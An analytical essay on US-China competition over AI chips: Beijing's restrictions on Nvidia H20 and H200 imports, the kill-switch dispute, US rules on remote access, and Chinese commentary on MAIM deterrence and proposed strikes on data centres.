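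Chinese critics have objected to how the state invests, though not to self-reliance itself. When the fund's third phase began, Caixin's *How to Better Mobilize Private Investment in the Chip Sector* (2024) acknowledged a debate over whether China needed it. The article called for managers who understood markets better, more money for young companies and more tolerance of failure. It also warned against crowding out private investors in mature parts of the industry. According to China Policy's digest *nudging private investment toward chip self-sufficiency amid corruption and market concerns*, a Caixin editorial blamed corruption on poor internal incentives as well as dishonest individuals. Other Caixin commentary said that even honest managers would face a difficulty, because the fund's shareholders want returns but many chipmakers struggle to make a profit.

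The government has taken some of this advice. The third phase will last longer than its predecessors and has invested in young companies that lose money. But it is also more centrally planned, which is hard to reconcile with the call for independent, market-minded management.

The editorial also expressed concern about overcapacity in older kinds of chip. China had 31 percent of the world's capacity for such chips in 2023, and TrendForce expected 39 percent by 2027, according to Pan. The Big Fund's third phase has mostly avoided these chips, but local governments have invested in them. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) reported that the city of Wuxi set up a 6 billion yuan investment company in September 2026 to buy a fifth of a new Hua Hong plant. The plant is due to make about 55,000 wafers a month from the end of 2027, using speciality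 processes, mostly at older nodes.

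## Nvidia's chips for China: eased controls and the kill-switch dispute

American restrictions on Chinese technology mostly tightened after 2018, which left few chances to see whether Beijing would relax if Washington did. The best chance came in 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling one AI chip to China in July and promised in December to allow sales of a much better one. Beijing kept most of these chips out. One of its stated worries was that the United States might be able to disable them remotely, so the episode also gives some idea of how China reacts to that kind of threat.

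### The H20 goes back on sale

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it weak enough to comply with the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company that even this chip now needed a licence, and sales stopped. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the administration reversed itself. According to *Semiconductors*, a survey of Chinese-language commentary (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), Nvidia and its competitor AMD could each resume selling one chip model in China after agreeing to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue there.

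The easing was narrow and came amid several other changes in export policy. In May the Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. That month it also restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July when Beijing agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths. In August it tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese company deciding whether to build a data centre around the H20 had good reason to doubt that it could buy more of the chips a year later.

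Chinese experts did not treat the reopening as a favour. Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics (not the official of the same name who became president of the Big Fund) saw four reasons for it. First, the argument that the H20 helped China's military was weak, because foreign experts thought the military avoided foreign chips as too risky. Second, Huawei's Ascend 910C already outperformed the H20. Third, Nvidia was losing too much business. Fourth, American companies such as Google and Oracle had bought so many of Nvidia's far better GB200 chips that H20s in China could not threaten their lead.

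Zhang thought H20 sales could slow domestic substitution for a while, but considered China's progress in chips irreversible because companies knew Washington might cut them off again. If a legal supply of H20s slows substitution, then the lack of them was speeding it up, which partly supports critics of export controls. An official who wants Chinese chips to replace American ones therefore has a reason to refuse the H20 whether or not it is safe.

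Wang Ning, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, had argued in May that American policy was shifting from keeping technology out of China to destroying the market for Chinese chips. On this view, offering H20s to China could be an attack on Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made this easy to believe when he said on television in July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that some senior Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases.

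### Trackers, kill switches and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the risk that the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way into a device. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely, with what is known as a kill switch, was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and hand over supporting documents.

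The lawmakers did make these proposals, and they did so because of smuggling. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sent them to Malaysia for delivery to Chinese customers. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, wanted to go further and prevent chips without a valid export licence from starting up. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that location checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels and that Nvidia had reportedly already built such a capability.

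Location checks would show Washington where a chip was but would not disable it. Foster's idea was closer to a kill switch, though it targeted smuggled chips, not ones China had bought legally. The Chinese regulator treated both as the same danger. This was not unreasonable from Beijing's side, because a chip's legal status depends on an American licence, and the H20 had just lost and regained its permission within three months.

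Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, saying that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, arguing that hackers would eventually find and exploit any control hidden in a chip, and that governments should not ask for one. He seems to have been addressing US officials as much as Chinese ones.

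Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a backdoor or a kill switch. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to deny it, but it had an equally strong reason not to install one, because its discovery would have frightened customers everywhere. Nvidia's denial concerned control of its chips, however, and the company has since gone some way towards tracking them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, testimony to the Senate banking committee in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had deployed its Fleet Intelligence technology to help detect smuggling and would share information with the US government (Huang, 2026). He did not explain how the technology works or whether it covers chips in China. Even so, Chinese officials who suspected Nvidia of helping Washington to trace its chips can now cite his testimony.

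The day after the summons, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" in a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" The demand was hard to satisfy because no test can show for certain that a complicated chip has no hidden functions, and it left Beijing free to accept or reject whatever Nvidia offered.

On the day of the summons, Shen Yi, an outspoken professor at Fudan University, wrote on the news site Guancha that American hegemony was forcing China to become a "hexagonal warrior", slang for a competitor with no weak side. However large an internet company was, he argued, relying on foreigners for its core components was "like building a house on someone else's foundation", and it might collapse in a storm. Xi had made the same comparison in almost the same words in a speech on cybersecurity in April 2016, two years before the ban on ZTE.

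Shen's article is therefore poor evidence that the kill-switch reports changed anyone's mind. The reports gave him another occasion to repeat what Xi had been saying for nine years, but they also made Xi's warning more alarming. Until then, the usual fear had been that foreigners would stop selling China new chips. A kill switch could also disable the chips China already owned, and in that respect it is closer than an embargo to the sabotage that advocates of MAIM have in mind. Beijing's response was still fairly mild. It directed its complaint at a company, demanded documents and steered buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

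### From a summons to a ban

In September 2025 the market regulator declared that Nvidia had violated China's antitrust law and opened a further investigation. The cyberspace regulator then told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had developed for China. Companies testing the chip were presumably considering buying it, so the July summons had not deterred them.

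A few days after Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, while officials would consider more advanced projects case by case. The ban did not cover data centres that private companies paid for themselves.

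Before the ban, Shanghai had already required half the chips in such projects to be Chinese, and the central government had extended that requirement nationwide, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. They think this guaranteed a market for Huawei and smaller Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Cambricon. The ban raised the required share from half to all. It came less than four months after Washington reopened H20 sales, so the easing had not persuaded Beijing to buy more American chips for the projects it controlled most directly.

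### The H200, and two sets of permissions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, although it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for licence applications with case-by-case review.

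The conditions were unlikely to reassure a Chinese regulator that had complained about backdoors six months earlier. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, to confirm that the chips were no more capable than the licence allowed. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China first had to go to America. Applicants also had to give Washington a list of the remote users in China and several other countries who would have access to the chips. Alibaba and Tencent rent out computing power to other companies, so this could have meant giving their customers' names to the US government.

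By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Beijing was slower to allow the purchases. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models for users. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China approved the first imports in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia was still leaving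 such sales out of its forecasts.

By then, Beijing was doing more than Washington to limit H200 sales. If all ten companies had licences for 100,000 chips each, Washington was willing to let them buy about a million. The Information reported that Beijing's approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. By early November, several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there legally had already cleared American export controls.

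On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. She put licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion. Spread over the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the estimate was too high.

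### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese AI companies would have bought far more Nvidia chips if both governments had let them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one source told Reuters. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. At list prices those cards would cost over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the latest quarter. Orders that large indicate real demand, though the cards may not be delivered, and Beijing had stopped companies from even testing a similar product the year before.

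Their preference makes sense given what Huawei could offer. Zhang Xin was probably right that the Ascend 910C beat the H20, but Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai that July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say that Chinese practitioners repeatedly described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One called them "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Even Huawei's earlier Ascend chips were not fully domestic. According to testimony to Congress, the company used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million pieces of silicon for them.

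Huawei's answer is to use more chips. At the conference it displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its newer processors so that they work more like one large computer. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to train large models, but that it does much less to lower the cost of running them. Triolo is more optimistic and thinks the system could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. He expects the first users to be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies and telecoms operators, because independent AI companies with a reliable supply of Nvidia chips have little reason to switch. Their engineers know CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and adapting a model to Huawei's chips takes time they could spend improving it.

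Some companies have partly switched to Chinese chips. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. But most training of the best Chinese models still relied on Blackwell-class chips in other countries, which Chinese companies used over the internet. Private companies had not become committed to self-reliance, although few of their executives would have said so in public. Their chip orders are better evidence of what they wanted than their public statements, and also show how Beijing's restrictions were hurting them.

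### Why Beijing held back

Distrust of Washington is the simplest explanation. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour agreements. The experts whom Duchâtel and colleagues surveyed generally expected a long contest whatever concessions Washington made, and believed that China should keep working towards technological independence even if the controls eased. This was a reasonable conclusion even without any belief in hidden kill switches, given how often the American rules had changed since April 2025.

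Distrust does not explain all of Beijing's choices, though. If officials mainly feared that Washington would disable Nvidia's chips, they had no good reason to make companies keep most of their H200s abroad. A kill switch would work just as well on a chip in Malaysia, and American regulators could more easily reach that chip by ordinary legal means. A fear of spying fits better, since a chip abroad is further from Chinese government networks. Letting companies train models on H200s is also odd if sabotage was the main concern, because a rival would want to interrupt the training of the most advanced models.

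A desire to protect Chinese suppliers explains these choices better. Chips that stay abroad do not take sales from Huawei inside China. Inference needs enormous numbers of chips and can often use weaker ones, so reserving it for Chinese products gives their makers a large market that they can serve. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips, and Beijing made exceptions for it. The policy resembles rationing more than a boycott, because it let the leading AI companies have some of what they could not get at home while preserving customers for Chinese chipmakers.

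Beijing protects its chipmakers largely because it expects to need them when Washington reverses its policy again. This makes distrust and protectionism hard to separate as motives, since they would lead to different behavior only if the United States became much more trustworthy. In that case, a government motivated only by distrust would start buying Nvidia's chips, while one that also wanted to protect its industry would hold off at least until Huawei could compete without help.

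Beijing may also have been bargaining. Jin Canrong, a political scientist at Renmin University, argued after the Busan meeting that China was now ready to fight back because Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong". The sequence of events gives the bargaining explanation some support, since Washington offered the H200 after Beijing rejected the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. But if Beijing wanted better chips, it should have welcomed the H200, and it let in only a small number. The Chinese participants whom Graylin met in July 2026 most often asked for Washington to take companies off its blacklists. They also wanted access to TSMC's factories, which would help Chinese firms produce chips of their own design. More Nvidia chips were not among their main requests. Bargaining may explain the timing of some refusals, but it does not explain the whole policy well.

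China's response only partly fits the expectation that policy softens when pressure eases. Its policy hardened in 2025 after Washington reopened H20 sales, then softened slightly in 2026, when demand for computing power was growing and the H200 was much better than anything Huawei sold. That small concession is some evidence that Xi's mind was not completely made up, since a leader committed to self-reliance above all else would have refused the H200 altogether. But it is also consistent with a settled policy that officials apply sensibly. Washington also eased its controls only partly, since it still withheld its best chips and restricted chipmaking machines.

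### Closing the route through foreign data centres

While Beijing was limiting chip imports, Chinese AI companies increasingly depended on computers abroad. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. The official also accused it of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Huang disagreed with the accusation. Triolo writes that Moonshot had allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

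Washington had been restricting this route for months. In its May guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) maintained that the licence requirement was not new. In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

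The main step was an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s, counted across all the data centres that an operator has linked together, which is far too little to train a leading model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already selling Chinese companies more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers, because officials fear that chips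 sent there will end up in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The government also asserted that some earlier arrangements had needed licences all along, which Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute. Chinese companies that had relied on those arrangements learned that Washington could declare them illegal afterwards. Any H200s they had kept abroad because of Beijing's import limits were now easier for Washington to cut off than chips inside China.

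The first reported effects were severe. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies under pressure from the new rule and from American AI developers' efforts to prevent distillation. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and Washington may still grant some licences. But supporters of export controls want to delay Chinese AI, so for them the forecast is a strong sign that the rule might work.

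The rule could also help Huawei. In July Triolo predicted that Moonshot would keep training its main models on Nvidia chips until Huawei's new system had proved reliable or the risk of losing access to Nvidia chips became unacceptable. Washington greatly increased that risk in November, when hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in.

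## What Chinese commentators say about threats to sabotage AI projects

In March 2025 the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that great powers should expect to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, an idea it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised the suspicion that Washington could remotely disable Nvidia's chips.

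Few Chinese articles discussed it. The reaction was much angrier in September 2026, when Chinese media reported that a former American official wanted the US to prepare for military strikes on Chinese data centres.

### How MAIM is meant to work

The argument is that governments would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival might use it to overpower them or might lose control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would probably threaten to sabotage the project before that happened. If every government can foresee this, none should expect to win by racing.

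The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. The government might therefore have to carry out its threat in peacetime, against a country that had attacked nobody.

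The threatened responses would escalate, starting with spying on a rival's AI projects. A state could then use hackers or insiders to covertly spoil the training of a model, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The last resort would be to physically destroy the data centres. The three proponents think sabotaging a large AI project is fairly easy compared with protecting one, so they say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government adopts it as a policy.

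To keep the arrangement stable, they also propose that governments tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. They recommend that companies build the largest data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and suggest that inspections could reassure rivals that a project is not a bid for dominance.

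The paper combines deterrence with controls on chips. It recommends that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear weapons material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue groups. It also recommends that the United States make more of its own chips. A Chinese official could read this less charitably, as an argument for enforcing the embargo better while threatening whatever China manages to build without American chips.

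But MAIM is supposed to be mutual. By most estimates American developers are some months ahead, so the first project to alarm a rival would probably be American, and China would have the stronger reason to threaten sabotage. A Chinese strategist might have welcomed MAIM as a way for Beijing to block an American superintelligence, but none of the Chinese commentators discussed below made that argument.

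### How Chinese media covered the paper

The best evidence on the MAIM paper's reception comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Its author, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays on advanced AI. The four were the MAIM paper; *Situational Awareness*, which called for an American crash programme to stay ahead; *AI 2027*, a scenario of a US-China race; and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

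The MAIM paper attracted the least attention, with only six articles discussing it, compared with 13 for *Situational Awareness* and more than 20 for each of the other two. Its readership was probably in the hundreds of thousands, because some accounts that cover AI on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, have millions of followers. A state-backed think tank discussed the paper, but AI Frontiers does not name the think tank or explain what any of the six articles argued.

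The study classified 85 percent of the 61 sources as neutral in framing, meaning that they took no position on the essay they described. The author interprets this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but taking no position is not sympathy, and a writer may stay neutral to avoid trouble. The figure is also almost no help in judging reactions to MAIM, because the about nine sources that did take a position could include all six articles on the MAIM paper or none of them.

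Although competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and most mentions were brief. The share was 60 percent for articles on *AI 2027* and 18 percent for those on Amodei's essay. If no article covered more than one essay, about half of the 19 articles on the other two must have mentioned it.

Chinese writers and editors also softened the essays' passages about China. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. An account called AI Era published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* with China removed.

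The author thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state. All four essays seem to be freely available in mainland China, and some sources openly discussed the passages about China, which would be odd if officials had banned the subject. The writers may have been censoring themselves, and they may also have thought their readers cared more about new technology than about geopolitics. The author offers both explanations for the small number of articles on the MAIM paper, since deterrence between the United States and China is a more sensitive subject than AI's near-term capabilities and interests these readers less.

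Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't distinguish between them. Either way, softening would change MAIM more than it would change the other essays. Amodei's list of dangers still makes sense without any mention of the Communist Party, but a summary of MAIM that omitted US-China rivalry would be an abstract theory about unnamed states, giving a reader in Beijing little reason to feel threatened. The paper's calm reception is therefore poor evidence that Chinese readers would stay calm about an actual threat.

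### Scholars who prefer talks

Chinese academics have also been reading American work on AI strategy. In March 2026 an AI governance research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese translation of a report by RAND, an American research organisation with long-standing ties to the US military. The centre's introduction, Yuan Luming (2026), *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, picks out as most striking the point that the United States and China, despite their differences, share an interest in avoiding a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

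This is close to the fear behind MAIM. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence has a motive for sabotage, but if both governments have the same fear, they also have a reason to cooperate. The Fudan editors stressed cooperation. They were introducing someone else's report and said its views were solely those of its authors, but their emphasis shows what at least one Chinese centre considered worth passing on from the American debate.

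Zhao Minghao, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, proposed that China and the United States divide AI issues into basic research, commercial uses and sensitive military uses, and make gradual progress on each (*China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, 2026). He also wanted the two governments to resume official consultations and coordinate more closely on biosecurity and the role of AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

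Zhao did not discuss sabotage, but his approach would let talks on easier subjects go ahead before the two sides had settled which AI projects a rival would refuse to tolerate, a question on which MAIM depends. It could also reduce a danger that MAIM would make worse. If AI systems helped run a country's nuclear forces, its leaders might mistake sabotage of those systems for the start of a nuclear attack.

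Both texts appeared before anyone in China was arguing about strikes on data centres. They show that some Chinese specialists took American fears about advanced AI seriously and wanted to discuss them, but they don't show how those specialists would react to a threat.

### A proposal to prepare for strikes

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House. The report examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect relations between the United States and China. Stokes defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers what each government might then do.

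Much of the report is cautious. Stokes argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, which might prove unworkable. He also doubts that AGI is the main goal of China's AI developers, as it is for Silicon Valley, although he thinks it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. If he is right on both points, there is less reason to risk a war by launching a preventive attack to stop AGI.

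His recommendations nevertheless include an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. He also says Washington should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and should stop American resources from helping Chinese AI. He calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI as well.

Stokes discusses strikes in the body of the report, but not in the summary or recommendations. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage about a "laggard state" that tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by getting people inside or by hacking. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also points out that ordinary munitions could destroy a data centre. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but CNAS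 considers cases in which either country is ahead, so the same reasoning would apply to a lagging China.

On 3 September Stokes told an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and worked from the science to policy. The options included preventive strikes before China had AGI. He acknowledged that they could lead to a general war. Attacks on data centres were no longer hypothetical, since Iran had hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March.

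Stokes's proposal differed from MAIM. He wanted American agencies to prepare to intervene, whereas the MAIM paper describes a threat that each side makes against the other, and much of the paper is about preventing accidents and misunderstandings. He was also a private citizen, and nobody has shown that the US government took up his idea. But he stated the most extreme part of MAIM, physical attack, simply enough that Chinese newspapers could report it in one sentence.

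### How the Chinese press reported it

The news reached China within a day. Guancha, the nationalist news site that had published Shen Yi's article on Nvidia, ran the story on the morning of 4 September under a headline that called the proposal utterly reckless. The phrase came from an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog. He had warned that strikes would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers".

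A longer version appeared on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada. It reads like an official statement, though no official signed it. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that openly discussing such strikes would still make relations more hostile and that technological competition was no reason for war. It also repeated China's usual position that AI should serve people, that humans should keep control of its military uses, and that nobody should turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs.

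Most of these accounts made the proposal sound firmer than it was. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, said the report proposed "military strikes on Chinese data centres", and left out the exercise and the diplomatic channels. The Taiwanese article *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (愛傳媒, 2026) was more complete. It included Stokes's doubts about when AGI would arrive and whether anyone would recognise it, as well as his call for talks with Beijing.

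The AI Frontiers study found the opposite pattern, in which writers summarising long essays about the future of AI tended to soften them by removing the conflict with China. Here the conflict was the news, and the coverage left out the qualifications. The type of outlet may explain much of the difference. The study covered mainly technology and financial media, while Guancha and Kankan report on world affairs and have good reason to feature an American threat.

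The most substantive reply came from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, in an interview with Kankan News. He thought Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon that they had to keep out of other countries' hands. He argued that the comparison was wrong because AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, would be the foundation for nearly all future technology, and nobody calls the internet a weapon. He concluded that the United States was growing impatient in its competition with China.

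Peng was answering Stokes, but his objection applies to MAIM as well. If AGI is like the internet, then a threat to destroy it is a threat against a country's whole economy, and no government could accept a rule that let rivals decide how far its technology may develop. A defender of MAIM could reply that only a bid for dominance would justify sabotage and that ordinary AI would be safe, but the same data centre can train a model for hospitals and a model for war. Peng's comparison also has a weakness. Advocates of deterrence worry that AGI could give one country decisive power over the others, and the internet never carried that risk.

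### Hu Xijin's reply

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a large online following, wrote the fiercest response. In a column on 4 September, he proposed that China treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He wrote that an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead would cost a few hundred million yuan, which China could well afford. He did not discuss the danger that American officers who saw such a missile on radar could not know its warhead was conventional.

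Hu seems to have relied on Chinese news reports of the proposal. His quotations from Hartung match the wording of the 华侨网 article almost exactly, which would be unlikely if he had translated them himself. He dwelt on the careers of the people involved, noting that Stokes had been a White House official and might become one again, and that Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS, later ran Asia policy at the White House. He also argued that Washington had already used force or pressure for economic ends, citing Venezuela and the Panama Canal ports.

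Hu's remedy was for China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, a number the Pentagon expected it to pass by 2030. He said he had made this demand many times before, so the American proposal gave him a new argument for a position he already held, much as the kill-switch reports had done for Shen Yi. He insisted that he did not want war and that firmness was the best way to avoid it. Like MAIM, his argument relies on deterrence, but to protect AI projects rather than restrain them.

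Five days later Hu (2026) returned to the subject in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*, a title that describes the Americans as desperate. On 8 September three American security agencies had accused six leading Chinese AI companies of copying American models by distillation, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had called Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that if China won in AI there would be no tomorrow. Hu presented the strike proposal and these statements as parts of one campaign. He advised China's top AI researchers to stay away from the United States for the time being.

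Hu drew confidence from the 2025 trade conflict. In his account, China had used strength alone to withstand American pressure and force Washington to soften. He wanted Beijing to be ready to use its other means of pressure. This is the clearest link in these commentaries between the earlier economic disputes and the threat of an attack. For Hu at least, the lesson of 2025 was that China should retaliate. He treated reduced dependence on foreign technology as a separate success.

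The column does not mention MAIM, but it bears on one of MAIM's stabilising measures, which is to build data centres in remote places so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. Hu cited American reports that China was building its biggest data centres in thinly populated parts of the north and north-west. Yet his threat to strike the American mainland did not depend on how many people died. If Chinese leaders think as he does, remote sites will do less to limit escalation than MAIM's proponents hope.

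How much weight Hu deserves is uncertain. He described himself as a retired journalist speaking as a private Chinese citizen. The authorities evidently tolerated his columns on this subject, since the news site ifeng carried three in ten days, whereas censors had deleted a technical report on the security of the Mate 60. But tolerating the columns falls short of endorsing them. A threat from a retired editor can be useful to a government because the government is free to ignore what he writes.

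On 4 September and again on 9 September, he urged Chinese think tanks to issue their own warnings. He probably would not have repeated the appeal if several had already done so. The think tanks may have been reluctant, which would fit with the small number of articles on the MAIM paper, but a few days is also a short time to write a policy report.

### What officials left unsaid

The Chinese foreign ministry seems not to have replied publicly to the strike proposal. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning did answer the distillation accusations on 9 September. According to Hu, she said that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance in science and technology and told Washington to stop making false accusations. The ministry may have treated the two differently only because the accusations came from three government agencies and the proposal came from a think tank.

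Beijing had another reason to keep quiet. 愛傳媒, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi. Ministers who wanted those talks to succeed had little to gain from a public argument with a former official. Hu's simpler explanation was that neither government discusses an all-out confrontation in public.

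Beijing may have been concerned despite its silence, because any plans to defend data centres against attack, or to threaten American ones, would be secret. The available reactions also do not show that the proposal strengthened hardliners inside the government. They come from two news reports, one researcher and one retired editor, and none of them points to a change in policy, a budget or an appointment, the signs that revealed the effect of the ZTE ban.

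Nearly all the Chinese commentators were reacting to threats of missile strikes and bombing. They hardly mention covert cyberattacks, which come well before any physical attack in MAIM and which Stokes thought less likely to provoke large-scale retaliation. The closest thing to a Chinese reaction to hidden sabotage is still Beijing's fairly mild response to Nvidia's supposed kill switch. Hu's threats of war are therefore a poor guide to what China would do if a training run failed and its engineers suspected foreign hackers.

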